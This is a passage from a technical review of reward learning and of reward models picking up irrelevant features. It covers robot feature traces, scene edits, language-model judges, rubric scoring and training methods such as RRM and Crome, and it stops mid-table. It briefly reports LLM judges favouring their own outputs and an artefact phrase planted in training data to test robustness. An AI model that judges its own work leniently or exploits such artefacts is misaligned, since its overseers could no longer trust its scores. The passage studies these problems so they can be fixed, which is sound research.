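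The loss has two parts. For every pair of states in a trace, it adds −log P(earlier state has more than later state), which makes the feature decrease along the trace. It also compares the starting points of different traces with one another, and likewise the end points. For each of these pairs it adds

−½ log[P(s has more than s′) · P(s′ has more than s)],

which is lowest when the two values are equal. This puts all the traces on the same scale. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, contains 741 pairs, so ten traces provide about 7,500 comparisons. They are far from independent, but the person has made only ten movements.

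The robot adds the new feature to its reward with a weight of zero, then goes back to the push it couldn't explain. It adjusts the weight of whichever feature the push changed most, normally the new one, and plans a new path.

Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with deep maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a neural network reward to whole demonstrations. They tested both methods on a seven-joint robot arm in three tasks, each with one missing feature: distance from a laptop, height above a table, or distance from a person. Both methods had access to the known features. FERL also received up to ten traces, and the other method received up to ten demonstrations, which were longer, averaging 61 states. FERL's reward was closer to the true one in every task and with every amount of data. It improved with more traces, while the other method's reward did not consistently improve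 with more demonstrations. FERL's rewards also produced better paths across 100 random pairs of start and goal positions.

Twelve people then taught the same three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to those of an untrained network. Rewards built from their features still beat deep inverse reinforcement learning, even though that method used expert demonstrations on the real robot. However, all 12 had technical backgrounds, the researchers told them which feature to teach, and experts supplied the pushes that set the weights. In a follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot learned every feature from scratch before combining them. This usually beat deep inverse reinforcement learning too, but the results were less clear when novices did the teaching.

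A trace can also contain confounded features. As the hand moves away from the laptop, it may tilt or move closer to the table's edge. Bobu and colleagues had trouble training on positions and orientations together because of such spurious correlations, so they gave the network only one or the other. This worked because they knew which kind of input each feature needed.

### Moving the object instead of the robot

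Suppose a cup stands next to the laptop and the person minds only when the arm passes over the laptop. Moving the arm away takes it farther from both objects, so the movement gives information only about the sum of their weights in the reward, just as comparing paintbrushes with mugs did for function and shape.

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person moves the laptop instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until that motion is acceptable. The arm's path, speed, posture and distance from the cup stay the same. Only its position relative to the laptop changes, so the edit provides information about the laptop's reward weight alone.

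FERRET trains on these edits with the same kind of loss as FERL, but it needs a model that can use information about objects. The relational model describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, its type, and attributes such as whether it is open or fragile. The same small network scores each object, and a smooth maximum combines the scores. Moving the laptop left and moving the hand right have the same effect on the relative position, so the model can learn from either kind of feedback. Two graph models receive less-processed geometry and must learn the relevant relations themselves.

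In the laptop-and-cup test, every model failed when it learned from robot movements. Each assigned high costs to the area where the laptop and cup had both stood, rather than linking the cost to the laptop itself. With scene edits, the relational model learned a cost close to the correct one. The graph models marked too wide an area as high-cost, and FERL's original model did not link the cost to the laptop.

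The relational model did not do best at everything. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The person's traces showed the penalty falling with distance from the laptop when the cup was open, and no preference when it was closed. The graph models had almost no error for the closed cup, which suggests that they may be better at learning when an attribute matters.

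Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and used five random seeds for each number of traces. They have not yet run a user study, so it is unclear whether people would naturally make such clean edits. A person who moves the laptop might also tidy away the cup, which would confound the two again.

Holding the robot still isolates the effect of an object, but not of its individual properties. If the teacher moves a toothbrush closer to the packing robot's bag, the robot can't tell whether the toothbrush matters because it is long and thin or because it isn't an art supply. To separate the two, the teacher would have to replace the toothbrush with clay, or change one property and leave the rest alone. Ngui and colleagues' extended-reality system allows the second kind of edit, such as switching a virtual cup from full to empty, but only for attributes an engineer has already listed.

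### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

People don't always know what they have failed to teach. Suppose ten demonstrations keep a coffee cup within a few degrees of upright but carry it anywhere from 5 to 60 centimetres from a laptop. The demonstrator may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this difference in variation between the two features to decide what the robot should ask.

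Their method first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. Since a large variation for one feature may be normal for another, it compares the measurements with simulated demonstrators who either attended to the feature or ignored it. It then scores every possible set S of neglected features:

P(S | variances) ∝ P(S) × Π P(variance of feature i | neglected if i is in S, attended to otherwise).

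A language model supplies the prior P(S) by estimating which features a typical person would care about in the task. This keeps the robot from asking about irrelevant features, such as the distance to a fork. The robot inserts the features in the most probable set into a sentence template, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. When it refits the reward, the new demonstrations have much more influence over the neglected features than the original demonstrations do.

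In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup, and the true reward depended on the laptop, the table, a nearby person and the cup's tilt. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, followed by up to five targeted ones. Whichever single feature the teacher neglected, the targeted demonstrations recovered a better reward than asking about random features did. The advantage varied more when the teacher neglected two features. Neglecting the table did little harm to begin with, because paths that did well on the other three features often stayed low anyway.

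Merker and colleagues then tested the questions on 12 people with a real robot. Each person gave three demonstrations per task with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about. The table gives the average change in normalised reward after refitting and the average scores on a standard workload questionnaire.

| Guidance | Change in reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
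|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Naming the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only approach that improved the reward, but the differences in workload and preference were not statistically significant. The improvement also depended on how the researchers weighted the demonstrations. When they weighted the original and targeted demonstrations equally, the reward got worse by 0.017 even after the robot had named the feature. When they applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The question may therefore have helped mainly by justifying the weighting, since without it the researchers had no grounds for assuming which feature a person was attending to. The question did still change what people did, because those who watched the robot instead often emphasised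 the wrong feature.

In this study, the researchers chose which feature the robot named, so it was always the right one. The results therefore don't show how well the detection step works with real people. That step would also miss the packing robot's problem. Everything the teacher packed was both an art supply and long and thin, so neither feature varied. The method would classify both features as well taught, and the robot wouldn't ask about them.

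### Confirming success in a new scene

Many robots get their reward from a classifier that predicts from camera images whether a task is complete. The classifier can be wrong when the goal stays the same but looks different, for example under new lighting. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) updates the classifier while the robot works, using signals that a human operator gives when an attempt succeeds.

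Confirmed images become positive examples, and all others become provisional negatives. The classifier's predictions never become labels, even when they trigger a reward. This prevents the kind of self-reinforcing mistake described in the previous section, where a system treats its own most common choice as correct. An updated classifier goes into use only if it does well on held-out labels, and its parameters then gradually replace the old ones.

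The researchers changed the scene twice while a robot learned to push a piece of candy, and twice while another learned to put away a medicine box. The updated classifier's agreement with the operator's labels fell after each change and then recovered, ending at about 96% for the candy and 91% for the box, compared with 46% and 40% for a classifier that never updated. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the test images came from the same collection as the training images. The figures also don't measure true success, because an unconfirmed success counts as a failure.

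The policies' success rates also suggest that the new labels helped with the tasks themselves. Under a large change in lighting, the full system succeeded in 93% of candy pushes and 73% of attempts to put away the box, compared with 70% and 47% without reward updates. However, these results too came from single training runs.

The missing confirmations could create a feature bias. Zhang and colleagues write the probability of a confirmation as

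P(confirmed | image) = q(image) × P(success | image),

where q is the probability that the operator confirms a success. If the operator confirms 90% of successes in bright light but only 45% in dim light, the same success gets half as many positive labels in the dark. The classifier could then learn to score dim images lower, so the operator's habits would have introduced a new spurious feature.

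### Letting a language model compare the behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) tried to correct the behavior of a mouse in a maze whose reward had been right from the start. The mouse earned points for reaching a piece of cheese, but the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner, so the mouse learned to go to the corner. The researchers assumed that they could neither change the training mazes nor compute the original reward in new ones.

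They paused training two-thirds of the way through and showed GPT-4 some of the mouse's paths. In 80% of queries, it identified that the cheese and its location were confounded. They then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of the resulting paths. They showed it each pair in both orders because it tended to favour whichever path came second. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it in place of the original reward for the rest of the mouse's training, which took place in the original mazes.

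The mouse reached the cheese in new locations more often in seven of the ten settings, which differed in how far the cheese could be from the corner during training. It did not improve when the cheese was always in the corner. Even a perfect reward model couldn't have helped in that setting, because going to the cheese and going to the corner would have earned the same score in every training maze. Each setting apparently had only one pair of agents, so some of the other differences may be due to chance.

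GPT-4 was right 77% of the time when judging whether a path reached the cheese, compared with 50% for guessing, but it solved only 10% of the mazes itself. Much stronger models exist now, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. Moving the cheese was the useful part of the experiment, because no judge could have told the two goals apart by comparing paths in the original mazes.

### What each kind of feedback costs

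| New feedback | Human effort | What it can separate | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on current outputs | About 1,000 comparisons a round, here made by a gold model | Features that differ between the policy's outputs | Features that always occur together in those outputs |
| Feature traces | About ten movements per feature | A missing feature from the known ones | Anything else that changes along the trace |
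| Scene edits | Moving objects while the robot repeats a motion | One object from its neighbours and from the robot's motion | Properties of the same object |
| Targeted questions | Three to five extra demonstrations | Neglect from indifference | Features that never varied |
| Success confirmations | A signal after each success | Success from the look of the old scene | Habits in when the operator confirms |
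| Language-model comparisons | Setting up varied scenes | A goal from its usual location | Errors in the model's judgement |

No experiment has compared all of these types of feedback on the same task, and the units of effort differ, but the differences in time can be large. Three demonstrations in Merker and colleagues' study took less than a minute, at about 16 seconds each, whereas labelling 1,000 pairs of responses at ten seconds a pair would take nearly three hours.

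The methods that require less effort from the person giving feedback shift some of the work to engineers. FERRET's relational model needs a list of object types and attributes, and targeted questions need a list of candidate features and a simulator to show how much each one normally varies. If "is an art supply" isn't on the list, a targeted question can't cover it. Bobu and colleagues avoid the list by learning the feature from movements, but the person must be able to express it as a movement, which is hard for something as abstract as comfort.

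Low-effort feedback also depends on someone suspecting the right error. A teacher who has seen the robot choose a toothbrush can put clay beside it and correct the reward with a few choices, but a teacher who has only seen the robot pack paintbrushes has no reason to try this. Labelling the policy's outputs takes far longer, but it can reveal errors nobody suspected, if the robot sometimes works at a table with clay on it. For language models, developers can also write pairs of responses that differ only in one suspected feature, much as a teacher can move one object and leave everything else in place.

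## Can an unchanged reward model be used on unfamiliar objects and tasks?

A robot can keep its reward model unchanged and alter the model's input, instead of correcting the model with new labels, traces or scene edits. If the packing robot's reward model scores paintbrushes correctly but is unreliable on clay, the robot can replace "clay" with "paintbrush" in the scene description before the model scores the scene.

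### Treating clay as a paintbrush

Amin and colleagues developed a method for this called GIFT (Generalizing Intent for Flexible Test-Time rewards). It uses a language model, GPT-4o in their experiments, to decide which replacements make sense.

The language model first infers what the person wants by comparing their demonstrations with reference trajectories from the same scenes, such as the shortest path a planner would take. Each trajectory is a list of measurements, such as the distance from an object to the backpack at each moment, with a description of each measurement. The language model then states this intent in terms of categories, such as keeping liquids away from electronics.

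The language model then turns the intent into a yes-or-no question, such as "is this an art supply?", and applies it to each new object. It maps a relevant object to the training object with the same role and labels anything else a distractor. The researchers repeat this ten times and keep the most common answer. The robot's position and other continuous measurements stay as they are.

Finally, the old reward R scores the altered trajectory:

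R̃(ξ′) = R(f(ξ′)),

where ξ′ is a trajectory with new objects and f is the mapping. In the experiments, R was a weighted sum of features, fitted with the maximum-entropy model.

Suppose packing a paintbrush scores 2 and packing a distractor scores 0. The new table holds clay, a dish scrubber and a toothbrush. For simplicity, assume each kind of mapping pairs the paintbrush only with the object that is its closest match under that mapping.

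| New object | Mapped by intent | Mapped by appearance | Mapped by wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling clay | Paintbrush, 2 | Distractor, 0 | Distractor, 0 |
| Dish scrubber | Distractor, 0 | Paintbrush, 2 | Distractor, 0 |
| Toothbrush | Distractor, 0 | Distractor, 0 | Paintbrush, 2 |

If distractors score like mugs, these scores don't depend on the weights the reward model has learned for function and shape. GIFT never uses the reward model to score the clay or the toothbrush directly, but it doesn't correct a model that scores shape.

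The demonstrations still can't show whether function or shape matters, so the answer has to come from the language model's general knowledge. In an illustration by Amin and colleagues, the candidate intents for packing paintbrushes are, in order, to pack art supplies, to move objects and to pack flat items. The intent based on shape, packing flat items, presumably ranks below packing art supplies because people more often pack for a purpose. That is usually a good guess, but a teacher who did want flat items, perhaps to fit a narrow pocket, would end up with a block of clay in the bag.

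### Tests with look-alike objects

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tabletop tasks with a robot arm. The two easier tasks were carrying a mug without taking liquid near anything water would damage, and sweeping paper items away from a spill. The two harder ones were packing a backpack with art supplies and storing valuables in a drawer. The objects came from a pool of more than 50, and each task's test objects differed from its training objects.

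The researchers used 250 pairs of trajectories per scene and three random seeds. Instead of asking real people, they used a known reward formula to determine which trajectory a person with the true intent would prefer, then measured how often each method's reward favoured the same one. They compared GIFT with methods that mapped objects by visual similarity, by the similarity of their descriptions, or with the same language model but no inferred intent. GIFT beat the next-best method by about 20% on the two harder tasks and 7% on the two easier ones.

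GIFT made fewer mapping errors than the visual and wording methods on objects chosen to mislead, wrongly accepting fewer irrelevant objects and wrongly rejecting fewer relevant ones. Some of these objects looked like a training object, as a broomstick looks like a paintbrush, and some had a similar name, such as "toothbrush". Others fit several groups. A metal paintbrush, for example, could be grouped with a pencil as an art supply or with a screwdriver as a metal object.

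The researchers also helped one version of those methods by using the test answers to choose the best threshold for calling two objects similar, but this mostly reduced one kind of error by increasing the other. Toothbrushes and broomsticks were more similar to paintbrushes than clay was, both visually and in wording, so no threshold on either measure could accept the clay and reject the toothbrush. The language model that was given no intent often failed to identify relevant objects.

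Amin and colleagues report that, in tests on a real robot arm, GIFT selected the clay, matching by visual similarity selected the dish scrubber, matching by wording selected the toothbrush, and the language model without an intent selected a salt shaker. For valuables, the same four methods selected, in order, an iPhone, a paper ring, a digital clock and a bottle of hand sanitiser.

These experiments are the most direct evidence on errors caused by an object's appearance, but they don't isolate shape from colour or texture. A broomstick and a paintbrush both have a long handle and bristles, and they may also be the same colour. The visual method compared objects using DINO, a neural network that condenses an image into a list of numbers without separating these properties. The researchers gave DINO three pictures of each object from an image generator, rather than photographs, and averaged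 its output. A test of shape alone would need objects that differ only in shape, such as a block and a thin stick of the same clay.

The errors also come from the similarity measures, not from a reward model trained on images. The experiments show that visual resemblance is a poor guide to an object's role, but not how often an image-based reward model would choose a toothbrush because of its shape.

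### What the error bound is worth

Replacing objects could distort the reward, so Amin and colleagues give a bound on the distortion. Let K(s, s′) be the similarity of two states under the inferred intent, from 0 to 1, and assume that

|R(s) − R(s′)| ≤ L(1 − K(s, s′)),

where L limits how quickly the reward can change as states become less similar. Adding up the steps of a trajectory then gives

|R(f(ξ′)) − R(ξ′)| ≤ L Σ (1 − K(f(s′), s′)).

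In the tested version, K is always 0 or 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. If the language model matches clay to a paintbrush, K is 1, and the assumption requires that the old reward already give both objects exactly the same score. A reward with weights (0, 2) gives them 0 and 2, so the assumption fails for every value of L. If K is 0, the bound allows an error of L at every step, which adds up to 100 over 50 steps when L = 2.

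Graded similarity scores would help with this. If the similarity is 0.9 throughout, the bound for the same trajectory is 10. Amin and colleagues suggest graded scores for this reason, and say that the bound gives only some intuition about the yes-or-no version.

Even then, the bound compares the new score with the score the old reward would have given the clay directly. GIFT is supposed to avoid that score because it is unreliable, so a small difference would mean the mapping had corrected very little. A useful guarantee would limit the distance from the true reward, which would require assuming that the language model's similarity judgments match the teacher's.

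### Where the mapping can fail

The inferred intent may be too narrow or too broad. "Pack painting supplies" fits demonstrations with a paintbrush as well as "pack art supplies" does, but it excludes clay. "Pack school supplies" would include a calculator. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that language models can vary unpredictably in how abstract an intent they infer. They checked that inferred intents resembled the true ones more closely than a generic sentence such as "the human prefers to move objects" did. This is a weak test, since "painting supplies" would probably pass it too.

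GIFT also has no way to abstain. The language model must label every object as either a training object or a distractor, and its instructions are to choose "distractor" if it finds no strong match. GIFT therefore treats an object the model is unsure about the same way as an unwanted one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cautious robot could have used its range of plausible rewards to decide what to ask. Amin and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates and follow-up questions to future work.

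The language model also needs object names, which the researchers supplied in these experiments. The word "clay" already indicates most of what clay is for. If a camera system labelled the clay a "grey block" and the toothbrush a "thin brush", the language model would again have to infer their uses from appearance.

New objects are also easier to handle than new goals. Amin and colleagues show that when the intent is to pack reading material, GIFT packs a notebook and ignores an art supply in the same kind of scene. But the method infers the intent from demonstrations, so a teacher whose goal has changed has to give new ones.

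### Adapting to preference examples in the input

Another way to handle a new goal is to train a reward model that takes a few of the person's choices as part of its input. Language models can similarly use worked examples in a prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study a simple version of such a reward model in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*.

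For each example, let d be the difference in features between two options, and let z be +1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. For a new pair with difference d_q, the model predicts

P(first preferred) = σ((1/N) Σ z dᵀ U d_q),

where the sum runs over N examples. The matrix U comes from training on many other people and then stays fixed.

Suppose again that the features are function and shape, and that U leaves them unchanged. If the teacher prefers clay to a toothbrush in a single example, z·d = (1, −1). The model then predicts a probability of 0.88 that the teacher will prefer a sketchbook to a chopstick, which differ in the same way. If the teacher had preferred the toothbrush, the prediction would be 0.12. But if the teacher chooses a paintbrush over a mug in every example, z·d is (1, 1) and the prediction is 0.50. A different U could move the prediction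 away from 0.50, but only according to what earlier people wanted.

Sun and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can't always learn a new person's preferences from choices alone, however many examples it has. With one feature and differences of ±1, the average of z·d approaches tanh(θ/2) as examples accumulate, where θ is the strength of the preference and tanh is a curve that levels off at 1. The model has to recover θ by multiplying this average by U. This requires U = 2.16 when θ = 1 and U = 6.03 when θ = 6, so no single U works for both people.

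Their proof covers only one layer of a simplified transformer, which can only apply a fixed linear map to the average, but they present the result as a fundamental limit of binary preferences that holds even for expressive models. The average determines θ, so a model that could undo the curve would recover θ. In the one-feature example, even the simplified model always predicts the more likely choice correctly, but with the wrong confidence.

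Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward difference Δ, with random noise, until it reaches a boundary. The average choice is then tanh(Δ/2) and the average time is tanh(Δ/2)/(2Δ). Dividing one by the other cancels the curve:

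Δ = ½ × (average choice / average time).

A single U now works for everyone, but the formula requires averages, so the method assumes that several people with the same preferences answer each question.

The researchers trained the simplified transformer and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on simulated people, then tested both models on people whose preferences came from either the same distribution or a different one.

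| Preferences and input | Simplified transformer | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, choices only | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| Familiar, choices and times | 87.8% | 90.5% |
| Unfamiliar, choices only | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| Unfamiliar, choices and times | 89.1% | 87.5% |

Simulated response times made predictions much better for unfamiliar preferences and somewhat worse for familiar ones. These times came from the drift-diffusion model itself, which is the most favourable case. Sun and colleagues also used real choices and response times from 42 people, who chose between pairs of foods and received a random item from the chosen pair. For a group left out of training, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 58.1% to 60.5% with four examples and from 63.1% to 70.5% with sixteen. The features were each person's own ratings of the foods, so the model started with a lot of information about the new people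 and only had to learn how they weighed their ratings.

Neither experiment involved judging written answers. In that setting, the judge's response times could introduce a feature bias of their own, because long answers take longer to read. The method would treat a slow decision as a weak preference even if the judge had no doubt.

### Using the examples but not their labels

Reversing every label in Sun and colleagues' formula reverses the prediction, but this is not guaranteed for a language model that takes the examples as ordinary text. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested reward models that receive a user's past choices in the prompt. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those examples, so that the labels described a user with the opposite tastes, and only 14.05% of the initially correct predictions changed.

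On one dataset, including the examples raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on its training data from 48.4% to 97.1%, but its accuracy on test data was only 53.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the questions a user had asked before. A user's question history would then be a spurious feature that helps a model recall a training user's choices but does little to predict what a new user prefers.

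Their alternative, P-TTT, stores each example as a small change to one of the model's weight matrices:

W ← W + η v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction associated with higher reward, and η sets the size of the change. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the update. With P-TTT, 77.81% of initially correct predictions changed after the swap, and test accuracy on the same dataset rose to 75.4%. On two other datasets, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 64.0% and from 51.1% to 61.3%.

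Each user gets a temporary version of some of the reward model's weights, so the model is not strictly unchanged, but the shared model stays the same and there is no retraining. The users were simulated, and the models were small, with up to a billion parameters. The labels may have more effect on larger models.

### Writing criteria for each prompt

CARMO adapts without any examples from the user. In this method, which Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, introduced, a language model writes criteria for a particular prompt and then scores responses against them. The total is a weighted sum,

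S = Σ βⱼ sⱼ,

where sⱼ is the score on criterion j and βⱼ is its weight. In their example, a student asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe. A reward model that associates bullet points with thoroughness might favour a shallow outline, while a criterion such as "depth of explanation" should favour actual analysis. Writing the criteria once and applying them to every response worked better than writing and scoring in a single step, which can end up judging two answers by different standards.

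Gupta and colleagues support CARMO with two theorems. The first is that a linear reward has lower error when all its criteria are relevant than when some are spurious. The theorem assumes that CARMO's criteria are relevant, which is what is in doubt. The second is that for any finite list of criteria, there is some true reward that the list can't predict at all. They use it to argue against fixed lists, but it also applies to the finite list that CARMO generates for a prompt.

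The test results are mixed. The table shows accuracy on the difficult chat comparisons in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The language models tested are old, but the comparison between methods is still informative.

| Language model | Plain prompt | Standard judging prompt | CARMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.9% | 67.7% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4 | 80.2% | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 80.4% | 82.4% |
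| GPT-4o-mini | 62.8% | 65.6% | 85.7% |

CARMO helped GPT-4o-mini enormously and made GPT-4 slightly worse. On safety and reasoning questions, it beat both alternatives with all four models.

Gupta and colleagues also trained policies on preference data labelled with CARMO. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO, its win rate against reference answers was 17.5% with CARMO's labels and 14.1% with the original labels. Adjusted for answer length, the win rates were 19.3% and 16.9%. The gain was larger before the adjustment in all four of their comparisons, which suggests that some of the improvement came from longer answers, even though CARMO is supposed to reduce the reward for length.

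### When adaptation imports the language model's biases

A criterion that the language model fails to write can't affect the score. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 difficult pairs of responses. In many pairs, the worse response was better formatted, more confident in tone or at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Experts wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. Judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with these criteria than with criteria written by a language model, and using more computation for the model's criteria didn't close the gap.

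The models handled explicit instructions well but often missed implied requirements. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks, even if the request doesn't mention them. If no criterion covers breaks, an itinerary without them can win because it is longer and more polished. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) concludes that model-written criteria tend to emphasise format and length, and that poor criteria can be worse than none. The 27-point gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary prompts, because the researchers picked pairs likely to mislead.

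The language model can also apply a good criterion unfairly. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a response contains commas or whether code passes a test. Most of the judges were more lenient towards their own output. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. This bias matters most when a model scores its own outputs during training, because the policy then learns from verdicts biased in its favour.

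A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced this bias but did not eliminate it. Pombal and colleagues also found that disagreement between judges is a useful sign that a criterion is vulnerable to self-preference. Neither method will catch a bias that all the judges share, such as giving long answers higher scores.

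## Can training stop a reward model from relying on irrelevant features?

Developers can also try to prevent a bias towards long answers while the reward model trains, instead of relying on a panel of judges to outvote it. The usual aim is counterfactual invariance, where changing only the irrelevant feature leaves the score unchanged. The packing robot's reward model should give equal scores to a block of clay and a thin stick of the same clay, and padding an answer shouldn't raise its score. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies the idea to prompts that differ only in the user's demographic details. Ordinary training doesn't enforce invariance, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't depend on which features make the winner score higher.

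### Adding comparisons that break the link

The most direct remedy is to change the data. Suppose developers give the packing robot's reward model pairs made up of a clay block and a clay stick, and label each pair a tie. The loss for a tie is the one FERL uses to make two values equal,

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. These objects differ only in shape, so Δ is the shape weight, and training pushes that weight to zero. The paintbrush comparisons still require the two weights to add up to 2, which leaves only (2, 0).

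*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that it is very hard to turn a response of length 100 into a true counterfactual of length 50, since cutting half the words usually changes what the response says. Kim, Oh and Lee still attempt this in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generating pairs of responses designed to separate content quality from verbosity.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) avoids rewriting responses by swapping whole responses between prompts. For a question about cleaning a paintbrush, a response that answers it beats one taken from a question about baking bread, even if the on-topic response lost its original comparison. If both responses come from other questions, the pair is a tie. In the tied pairs, neither response is therefore preferred for its bold text or extra length, and in the other pairs a long response about bread loses to a short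 one about paintbrushes.

Each original comparison yields 14 new ones without new human labels. The researchers took a random half of these and kept those where an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded the training set from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on the difficult chat questions rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. When the models picked the best of 64 responses, the average length of the chosen response fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770, and the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%.

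The ties seem to matter less than the other swapped pairs. Policies had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% when trained with ties and 51.7% without them, but the version without them did slightly better on another benchmark.

Liu and colleagues argue that adding the swapped pairs removes an artefact's influence even if the original comparisons confound it with quality. This requires the artefact to be independent of the prompt. Length and bold text meet that condition, but agreement with the user's opinion doesn't, because the prompt contains the opinion.

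The argument is weaker than it looks even for length, because the swapped pairs never compare two on-topic responses. A flexible network could fit all of these pairs and still favour longer responses among those that are on topic. The method nevertheless worked on a planted artefact. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data, then to some of the candidates in best-of-N selection. The model trained on swapped pairs picked candidates with this phrase less often than the ordinary model did.

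*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines swapping with rewriting in a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version is labelled the winner. But a clearer explanation may also be longer, so these pairs could teach the reward model to favour length. Crome therefore also pairs the same two versions with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs with a winner and the tie loss on the rest, weighted equally in the experiments.

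Nobody has to name the irrelevant features, because the rewrites target only the relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model, the error depends mainly on the number of relevant features and the number of examples, and grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. The proof assumes that every feature is either present or absent, that each rewrite changes exactly one relevant feature, and that relevant features don't affect irrelevant ones. The last assumption excludes cases where making an explanation clearer also makes it longer, which the ties are meant to handle.

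The table gives RewardBench accuracy for three models that read both responses together and predict which is better. All three started from the same 9-billion-parameter language model.

| Questions | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
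| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

With Bradley-Terry reward models, Crome's average lead over RRM shrank to two points, and Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat (65.8% against 69.2%). The researchers also tested the models after paraphrasing the inputs or adding irrelevant text and code. Crome was the most accurate on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. However, its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to the unaltered questions, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of Crome's advantage on the altered inputs came from its higher accuracy on the unaltered ones.

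Crome requires knowing what good answers have in common instead of knowing the bias. A language model lists these qualities, and any quality it leaves out gets no rewritten pairs. *RubricBench* found that language models often miss requirements that a prompt only implies.

### Giving the bias its own score

If developers can measure the bias, they can give the reward model somewhere else to put it. *ODIN* (2024) attaches two scoring heads to the same network, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L). The sum Q + L goes into the usual Bradley-Terry loss, so the two heads together have to explain the judges' choices. An extra loss separates them:

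|ρ(Q, length)| − ρ(L, length),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation within a training batch. The loss is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score correlates with it perfectly. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on Q alone.

*ODIN* reports that this almost eliminates the correlation between reward and length, and that policies trained this way did better at a given response length than policies trained with an explicit penalty on long responses. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, a policy trained with ODIN wrote responses averaging 1,559 characters, compared with 2,416 for a policy with ordinary training. Its length-adjusted win rate was higher (48.3% against 33.5%), but its unadjusted win rate was lower (37.1% against 41.1%). Whether ODIN improved the policy therefore depends on how much credit longer answers deserve.

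A reward model's score can depend on response length even when the correlation between them is zero. Suppose a third of the responses have 40 words, a third have 80 and a third have 120, and the model scores them 0, 2 and 0 respectively. Length completely determines the score, but the Pearson correlation is zero because the rise from 40 to 80 words cancels the fall from 80 to 120.

Removing the correlation also removes some real information about quality. If the correlation between true quality and length is c, a score uncorrelated with length can have a correlation with quality of at most √(1 − c²). This limit is 0.87 when c is 0.5 and 0.44 when c is 0.9. In the packing robot's training data, function and shape always go together, so a quality score uncorrelated with shape would have to rate paintbrushes and mugs equally, and the head that the developers discard would hold everything the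 model had learned.

### When longer answers are better

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found this drawback in practice. People who ask for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually prefer a longer, more detailed answer, whereas a question about what makes garlic spicy needs only a short one. The researchers trained reward models on human comparisons of answers to questions, using a 7-billion-parameter language model. They divided the data into length-sensitive and length-neutral pairs based on the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers.

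| Method | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, length-sensitive pairs | Errors, length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
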